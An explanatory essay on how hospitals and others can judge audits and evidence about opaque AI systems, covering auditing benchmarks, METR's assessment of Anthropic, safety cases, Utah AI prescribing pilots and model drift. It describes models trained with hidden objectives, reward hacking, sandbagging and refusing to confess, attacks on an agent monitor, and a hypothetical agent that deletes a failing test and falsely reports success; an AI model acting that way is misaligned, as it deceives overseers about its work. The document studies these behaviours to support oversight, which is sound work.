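Warnings can also disappear along the way. Suppose the developer discovers that its model often drops the word "not" when it summarises long medical notes. The warning must pass from the developer to the adapting company, then to the software company, and finally to the hospital. If each passes on 80% of the warnings it receives or discovers, the share that reaches the hospital is

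0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The warning may also be out of date by then, because adapting the model might fix the problem or create new ones. Someone has to repeat the tests on the version the hospital will use, as after any update.

### When second-hand understanding is enough

Second-hand understanding can justify process-based trust under four conditions, which a hospital could check as follows.

| Condition | What the hospital can do | What is missing if the condition fails |
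|---|---|---|
| The expert understands the relevant part of the process | Ask her to predict the effects of specific changes, then make them | There is no understanding to pass on |
| She is independent | Ask who paid her, who could block publication and whose results she used | Her agreement with the supplier may add little |
| Others can check her work | Ask whether another team with access to the system has repeated her tests | Nobody may notice an error or a false claim |
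| She passes on the limits with the verdict | Ask which versions, patients and equipment her findings cover | Doctors cannot tell when to stop trusting the system |

As in any counterfactual test, the expert's predictions need to cover a mix of outcomes, and they should be more accurate than those of someone who has seen only the network's record.

Experts need to check each other's work because laypeople are poorly placed to detect dishonesty. Hardwig notes that bias or bad faith does less harm among an expert's peers, who can test her arguments for themselves. Peers can test claims about a network only if they have access to it. When only the developer can read a model's activations, outside experts have to take some of the developer's findings on trust, much as a layperson would.

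Experts may also disagree about how a network works. Hardwig says that a layperson who cannot tell which experts are best should suspend belief if she can. A hospital in this position would have no process-based reason to trust the network on the disputed point, but it could still consider the network's track record.

An expert's report should help a doctor judge when to trust the network. For example, the expert might report that version 3 relied mainly on the lungs in adults' chest X-rays, that it often misread scans from portable machines, and that nobody had tested it on children. A doctor who reads this has some process-based reason to trust the network's readings of adults, a reason to doubt its readings of scans from portable machines, and no second-hand grounds for relying on it with a child. She couldn't make these distinctions if the expert had written only "We examined the network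 and found it safe."

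## Judging an audit of an opaque system

An auditor might write "We examined the network and found it safe" after a week of typing questions into a chat window or after a year of experiments on the weights. A hospital that reads this sentence needs to know what the auditor could examine, how often the auditor's methods catch a fault when one exists, and whether anyone removed evidence from the report before publication.

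### What an auditor can examine

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which only lets auditors send an AI system inputs and read its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Outside-the-box access adds information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. The table separates the training data from the developer's procedures because the two support different conclusions.

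| Material | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Edit inputs and compare the answers | Whether a suspected cause changes the output | Causes that nobody suspects |
| Weights and activations | Search for inputs that cause failures, change activations, retrain a copy | Whether an internal pattern affects the output | How most of the network works |
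| Training data | Look for shortcuts, biased samples and wrong labels | What the network could have learned | Whether it did learn it |
| Developer's procedures | Interview staff, read test results, attack the safeguards | Whether the developer would notice a fault | How the network produces an output |

An auditor can learn about a model's process from its outputs alone. Just by editing prompts, Karvonen and colleagues' system found that two parameter names had misled Gemma. But an auditor who never thinks to vary an applicant's car will not find a penalty for red sports cars. An auditor with access to the weights can use a program to calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, much faster than by trial and error. They can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to test for an ability it does not normally show.

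Developers often refuse white-box access because a copy of the weights could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could run the auditor's tools through a secure interface or have the auditor work on site, so the weights wouldn't have to leave the company.

An audit of procedures can be thorough and still supply no process information about the model. METR's *Updates* describes an audit of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. An employee of METR, the evaluation organisation, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's customers can learn from this how easily an agent might misbehave unnoticed, but not what would lead it to misbehave.

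### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can measure how often audits succeed only if they already know the right answer, so they train a fault into a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind exercise of this kind. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models gave recipes with chocolate higher scores.

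Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three with access to its weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and did not find the objective. This is encouraging evidence that a well-equipped team can find a hidden objective, but it comes from a single model. The exercise also cannot show whether the three teams succeeded because of the weights or the training data, because the fourth team had neither.

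Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing methods on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users even when they were wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using a stricter method for half.

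The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
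|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For each of the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned the target's responses to the auditor. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the auditor used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could make the target continue plain text, it never tried to.

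All the tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best three tools. On the easiest group of targets, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stricter training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sometimes a tool gave a good clue that the auditor did not follow up. For instance, in a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

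These results do not show that an ordinary chat window is enough for an audit. The three best tools use only prompts and outputs, but they require control over the raw text the model receives, which commercial services, including Anthropic's, often withhold. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on capability tests.

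A stronger auditor might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and might get more out of the white-box tools. But developers' models are also becoming more capable, and a capable model may hide faults better than the targets in this benchmark.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an auditor then reports finding none. Let p be the hospital's initial probability and d the auditor's detection rate, the chance of finding a fault that exists. If the auditor never reports a fault in a sound model, Bayes' rule gives

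P(fault | clean report) = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 100 of 1,000 such models have a fault, an auditor with a detection rate of 58% finds 58 of them and misses 42. The 900 sound models also receive clean reports, so 42 of the 942 models with clean reports, or about 4.5%, have a fault.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average for all tools on the hardest targets | 8.0% |
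| 35.5% | Chat alone | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | Best tool | 4.5% |
| 86.6% | Best tool on the easiest targets | 1.5% |

Even with the best tool, a clean report reduces the hospital's doubt by only about half. To lower that doubt from 10% to 1%, the auditor would have to find about 91% of faults.

The figures overstate how well a real audit would work, because the benchmark's auditor had ten guesses and knew that each model had a planted behaviour, which a real auditor would not know. A supplier would not call a report clean if it listed ten possible faults, and its customers would have to investigate all ten. If the auditor could make only one guess, and its best guess was right in half of the successful audits, the best tool's detection rate would fall from 58% to 29%. A clean report would then lower the chance of a fault only to 7.3%.

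False alarms also make an audit less reliable, but AuditBench cannot measure how often they occur because every target had a planted behaviour. If an auditor reported faults in 20% of sound models, the 1,000 models would produce 58 true alarms and 180 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Clean reports would also be slightly less reassuring, since 42 of the 762 models that received them, or 5.5%, would have a fault.

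The hospital could ask for a second audit. If the two audits were independent and each found 58% of faults, both would miss only 17.6% of them, and two clean reports would lower the probability that the system has a fault to 1.9%. But some faults are much harder to find than others. Using only chat, the AuditBench auditor correctly identified the behavior in 60 of 64 runs on models that withheld information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 runs on models that deferred to users. If a method finds the same 58% of faults every time, a second clean report from it doesn't lower the probability any further.

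A second audit may be more useful if it uses a different method from the first. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor found the deferential models in 41 of 64 runs but found the models that protected animals in only 37. A hospital choosing a second auditor should therefore ask how each candidate's methods differ from the first auditor's.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

AuditBench's detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. With a tool that had the target model continue plain text, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of targets trained on documents. The four groups were the same size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% for the two groups trained on conversations. The documents described the targets' own behaviour, and training on them closely resembles continuing plain text. The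 tool may therefore have led the targets to reproduce some of that material, and a real fault may have no documents describing it.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Narrow training can leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. But the base model may also have had its own faults, and an auditor who found one would get no credit for it.

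Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as rules about whether to buy a car. In general conversation, the models scored 85.7% of the original model's level, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models with a less damaging method and reran the same interpretability tools.

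One of the tools, the logit lens, translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. It recovered the hidden rules better in the models whose general abilities had improved most. In a separate set of 19 models, its success correlated with the models' general knowledge at 0.76. Damage to the models may therefore have made the tool look less useful than it would be on an intact one. These are correlations, and they come from models far smaller than AuditBench's. But according to Wang and colleagues, AuditBench checked only whether its models showed the planted behaviour, not whether their general abilities were damaged.

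A real fault could therefore be harder or easier to find than the benchmark suggests. The best test would use faults like those the hospital is worried about. Wang and his co-authors built models with faults of this kind, including one that favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman and another that chooses lower doses for Asian patients.

### How an auditor's instructions affect the result

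Automated auditors are also affected by what their operators give them to read. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario, the target model responds, and a judge scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure reward hacking, which in its tests meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task.

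The experiment covered four combinations of auditor and target, usually with 20 audits in each condition. When the auditor could draw on a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, average scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. When the auditor could read transcripts of the target cheating or not cheating on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

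A summary of the benchmark, with no transcripts, produced most of the increase, so the auditor didn't need to learn the target's weaknesses from transcripts to get most of the benefit. The summary probably gave the auditor a better idea of what kind of scenario to write. The increase disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and neither the summary nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested.

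So two honest auditors could give the same model very different scores. A score of 1.3 might mean the model rarely cheats, or that the auditor wrote scenarios with little temptation to cheat. An audit report should include the auditor's instructions, and the auditor should try several versions of them before drawing a conclusion. Refusals can also bias a comparison. When Slater and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to audit for compliance with harmful instructions, its provider blocked some requests as a possible cybersecurity risk.

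### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test case for judging an audit, because the auditors had unusual access and the public saw little of what they found. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, so the assessment covers the developer's progress and procedures and does not explain how any Claude model produces an answer.

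The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the audit for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR called its access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Still, METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

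Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis of the benchmark scores | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
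| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the range across analyses because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method. A reader who saw only the interval would be too confident. METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this a subjective and very uncertain judgement.

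AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) included that restriction and warned that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

Access to internal data was valuable because staff's impressions would have been misleading. According to Brinsa, employees who answered informal polls estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, so this figure is compatible with models improving only twice as fast.

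METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, the company's public risk report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

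In an earlier review, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not all of its reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A customer who read only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would not know that Anthropic's own report had failed to establish this.

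### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Its reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as accepting that AI was speeding up the company's research, and reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

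The reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of a successful training method are valuable to competitors. But readers cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary, and they have to trust METR that the missing evidence supports its conclusion. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

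The evidence readers can examine gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. A reader with little confidence in METR should stay close to that range, while one who trusts its judgement has reason to favour a figure near 2. Neither can check the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, which would at least let people with no ties to METR or Anthropic read it.

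Some audits lose less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A developer can also limit an audit before there is anything to redact. Midway through the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, so the assessment provides no evidence on that question. Bot Mutiny points out that METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the change does not suggest that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

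### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2022, Deborah Raji and colleagues compared proposals for auditing algorithms with audits in fields such as finance and environmental protection. They distinguished auditors employed or contracted by the audited company from independent outsiders. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but often have no right to the information they need. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits are unlikely to hold companies to account unless the rules also settle matters such as auditors' access, how auditors are chosen and what happens after a bad report.

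An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect their accuracy. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

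METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it took no fee from Anthropic, although it accepted free tokens for using the company's models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it does not need AI companies' money, but it still depends on their cooperation. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

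An auditor's independence can depend as much on who controls the report's wording as on who pays. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under another unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, although METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It is a useful second opinion on Anthropic's evidence, but it is less independent than an audit in which the auditor gathers most of the evidence and controls the wording.

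### Rules on outside audits

Most legal duties to arrange outside audits are weak or new. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require developers to hire any. An earlier California bill would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar disclosure-based approach.

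The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to independent outside evaluation of their most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Under the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to a model for that purpose. It has been able to fine the developers of such models since August 2026.

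None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate. They also focus on large developers and severe risks, so an audit that satisfies them may not test whether a hospital's model misreads scans from portable machines. A hospital worried about this would have to write that test into its contract with the supplier.

### A checklist for reading an audit

The table lists seven things to look for in an audit report, with the answers for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

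| Item | What to ask | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could the auditors test the system, or only read about it? | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models |
| Independence | Who chose the methods and controlled the wording? | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact |
| Payment | Who paid, and what else does the auditor need from the company? | No fee, but free tokens and a need for future access |
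| Scope | Which question did the audit answer? | How fast models were improving on well-specified tasks |
| Model version | Is the system in use the one the auditors examined? | Anthropic's models up to October 2026, including unreleased ones |
| Detection power | How often do these methods find a known fault? | No such test, but a stated range of 1.3 to 3 times |
| What was withheld | What is missing, and do the conclusions depend on it? | Most of the most informative evidence, with its importance disclosed |

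Reports often leave out detection power, but a hospital can ask for a direct test. The supplier could train ten copies of its network with different faults, such as relying on text markers or ignoring one lung, and mix them with sound copies. The auditors would then examine all the copies without knowing which were faulty.

If the auditors found all ten faults, their true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%, because an auditor with that rate would find all ten about 5% of the time. With a 10% prior and no false alarms, a clean report on the real network would leave at most about a 2.8% chance of a fault, provided any real fault was no harder to find than the planted ones. If they found only four of the ten, a clean report would give the hospital little reassurance.

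## Setting and revising the level of reliance

A hospital with a test record, an expert's findings and a clean audit report still has to decide what to let a network do. Radiologists could approve every reading before it is used, review readings afterwards, check a sample or check none. The best choice may differ between adults and children, or between two scanners, so the hospital should decide separately for each use.

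### Combining the evidence for one use

Suppose the hospital wants a network to act as a second reader of chest X-rays, flagging scans that a radiologist may have misread. The table shows what the hospital knows about version 3.

| Basis | Evidence held | How the hospital tested it | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 errors in 600 readings | Compared the readings with later diagnoses | Adults, main scanner |
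| Process | The network relies mainly on the lungs, ignores printed text and overestimates illness on portable scans | Asked an expert to predict the effects of edits to 200 scans, then made them | Adults, main and portable scanners |
| Purpose | The supplier designed it to assist a radiologist | Read the contract and compared the training data with its own patients | Adults, as a second reader |

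All three rows cover adults on the main scanner with a radiologist present, so the hospital can start by using the network under those conditions. No row covers children. Letting the network read scans alone at night would go beyond its purpose, even with the same patients and scanner.

A strong row does not make up for a weak one, so the supplier's good intentions cannot replace a test on children. But process information can extend a record to new conditions. If the hospital buys a scanner that differs only in where it prints text, the old record is still a reasonable guide, because the edits showed that text does not affect the network's readings. Without that finding, the hospital would need a new record before relying on the network with the new scanner.

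### Safety cases

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as an argument and a body of evidence showing that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and they are supposed to keep it up to date until the system is retired.

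The hospital's main claim would be that the network is safe enough as a second reader for adults on the main scanner. This depends on smaller claims, such as that the network is rarely wrong and that radiologists will notice when it is. The test record supports the first but not the second, and experiments with biased models suggest that clinicians often fail to notice a model's errors. Writing out the argument makes the missing support easier to see.

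*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites several safety case templates for AI. One, published in 2024 by researchers at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, is for arguing that a model cannot give much help with cyberattacks. The developer lists ways an attacker could use the model, chooses test tasks to represent them, and checks whether the model can do the tasks. This requires little process information, provided the model does its best on the tests. If the model can do the tasks, the developer cannot use this argument and would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

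Anthropic more recently made a similar argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review found that a safety case can reach a reasonable conclusion from inadequate evidence.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she recommended trying to show that it is unsafe instead. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006 supports her concern. Fuel caught fire after the aircraft refuelled in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. That record discouraged them from examining how the aircraft could fail. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking a separate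 team to look for flaws in its safety case, and by deciding in advance which findings would make it stop using the network.

### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the app then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The pilot includes no published account of how the network reaches its decisions, so performance is the state's main basis for increasing its reliance on the system.

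| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Upper limit on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Depends on the sample |

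The limits come from the rule of three. They assume that later patients resemble earlier ones and that reviewers catch every error. If the second stage covers another 500 patients, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* suggests, the limit after that stage would be 0.5%.

To advance in the pilot, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. If they disagreed with 25 of the first 500, it could be as high as about 7%. The state also needs to know what each disagreement was about, because some would be harmless, such as a preference for a different cream.

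Reviewers may also approve a bad prescription. If they catch a share c of the errors, the upper limit after n clean reviews becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × c)

Suppose each physician catches 60% of errors. Two physicians working independently would catch 84%, so 100 clean reviews would give a limit of 3.6% instead of 3%. After another 400 clean reviews by one physician, the limit would be

3 / (100 × 0.84 + 400 × 0.60) ≈ 0.9%

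The limit would be higher if the two physicians tended to miss the same errors, perhaps because both found the same treatment plan convincing.

In the third stage, a rare fault could go unnoticed for months. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a new fault affects five of them. The chance that a 10% sample misses all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. After six months, the chance that the samples had included at least one faulty prescription would be about 96%, but 30 patients would have received one. Physicians might find the fault sooner if patients reported side effects from it.

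Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. We can't put a limit on the error rate from that figure without also knowing how many errors there were.

An earlier Utah pilot shows the danger of combining different uses in one record. A system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 reviews found no errors, that would put an upper bound of 1.2% on the overall error rate. But 250 prescriptions spread evenly over 192 drugs would give most drugs only one review. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance.

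### Limiting harm the record does not cover

The Nolla pilot limits the harm an undiscovered fault could do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. It cannot order oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. A patient who gets the wrong cream may have irritated skin or no improvement, but can usually stop using it. Weekly check-ins give the company a chance to notice such problems, and patients can ask for a physician at any time.

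The app also has fixed rules that block or refer some patients, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. People wrote these rules and doctors can read them, so process-based trust in the rules is possible even though the network is opaque.

But a rule is only as reliable as the information it uses. One rule excludes patients with a severity score above 3.5. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app generates a severity score after analysing photographs. If the rule uses that score, it will not exclude a patient with severe acne whom the network mistakenly scores at 3. The rule on pregnancy similarly depends on what the patient knows and discloses.

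The pilot also gives Nolla reasons to be careful, which is modest evidence about purpose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the earlier renewal pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

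Nolla's permission is much narrower than a medical licence, which is largely why a few hundred reviews might be enough. Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and sees promise in areas such as radiology. A good record with adult acne would be weak evidence for extending the permission to younger patients and almost none for extending it to radiology.

### Why evidence expires

An update can change how a system works while its name and purpose stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change to language models that companies provide over the internet. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, for instance by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Customers may not notice either kind of change.

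Even a supposedly fixed model can behave differently from one month to the next. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studied a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. The model used its reasoning mode in 59% of runs in June, but in every run in the setup that the researchers later recovered. One measure of bias had halved while a related one was unchanged, so a single overall score might have hidden the difference.

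*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Updates can change the behaviour of smaller systems too. In a pilot test, *Alteron* (2026) compared four successive versions of a text classifier, which developers had retrained, distilled into a smaller model and then quantised (stored with less precise numbers). Behaviour worsened in 16 of 81 comparisons, and 11 of these cases were serious enough to block a release. Quantisation accounted for only one of the 16, so some updates may need less retesting than others.

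A single changed result is much weaker evidence that a model has been updated. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a hidden change to the service, but language models often give different answers to the same question. A comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found large changes on several tasks, but the same version also gave inconsistent answers, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Testers need to measure this ordinary variation before attributing a change to an update.

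*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing versions:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

An outcome here is a type of decision, such as answering or referring the case to a person. Suppose a company reruns 500 old acne cases after an update, and 40 switch between prescribing and referring, so D is 8%. If only 10 cases switched when the company ran the old version twice, the update probably caused most of the changes. A physician can examine all 40 to see whether the new decisions are better or worse. But D doesn't count a switch from the right cream to the wrong one, because both are prescribing decisions, so the company also has to score the prescriptions.

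*RADE* also recommends testing each update on new cases, since a fault can move to a place the old tests do not cover. In ride-sharing, for example, after platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger's request, Mejia and Parker no longer found discrimination when drivers accepted requests, but they found it in later cancellations, where an auditor who repeated only the original test would have missed it.

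*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that consistently predicts which answers an update will make worse, so there is no reliable shortcut for choosing which old answers to recheck.

If a hospital has 500 clean reviews of version 3 and 60 of version 4, the reviews of version 4 alone support only an upper bound of 5% on its error rate. The hospital can give the older reviews some weight if the two versions behave alike on the same scans. It should also repeat on version 4 the edits that supported its process information about version 3, because the new version may have started to use the printed text that version 3 ignored.

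### Responding to a surprising failure

One error after 500 clean reviews raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 0.6% to about 0.9%. The count alone gives the hospital little reason to abandon the network. But the error may reveal a kind of case that was missing from the record, and without knowing the cause, the hospital can't tell how many other cases it affects.

Suppose the network misses a collapsed lung in a patient with a pacemaker. The cause might affect only this scan, every patient with a pacemaker, every scan that shows metal, or every collapsed lung. The hospital should first stop relying on the network in all the groups where another miss could be serious. It can then test each group separately:

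| Group tested | Errors |
|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and pacemaker | 9 of 60 |
| Collapsed lung and other metal | 0 of 60 |
| Collapsed lung and no metal | 0 of 60 |

These results suggest that the problem involves pacemakers. The hospital could keep radiologists in charge of scans that show pacemakers and consider using the network again for the others. However, the error rate in each group could plausibly be as high as 5% even after 60 clean results, so the hospital may need more tests first. Digitally removing the pacemaker from the scans where the network failed would show whether the pacemaker was the cause.

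Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant were right to keep trusting the other controllers when one failed, because the controllers worked independently. A language model uses the same weights for translation, arithmetic and programming, so one fault may affect several functions. But people are poor at guessing which functions, since they expect a model's abilities to be grouped like a person's. A company that finds an error in arithmetic should test the model's other functions before deciding whether to suspend them.

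Some failures also cast doubt on the record. If a programming agent deletes a failing test and reports that every test passed, its earlier reports of success are suspect too. Its employer should withdraw it from all unsupervised work until someone has checked those reports independently. A date written in the wrong format doesn't raise this doubt, so the employer can fix the date and check similar code.

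| Failure | What to suspend first | When to widen the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong output in one kind of case | That kind of case and others that might share the cause | Tests find the same fault elsewhere |
| An unannounced model update | Unsupervised use of every function that depends on the old record | Retests show serious changes |
| False reports about the system's own actions | All unsupervised use | Already applies to the whole system |
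| A severe injury from an unknown cause | All unsupervised use that could cause similar harm | Reviewers cannot limit the possible causes |

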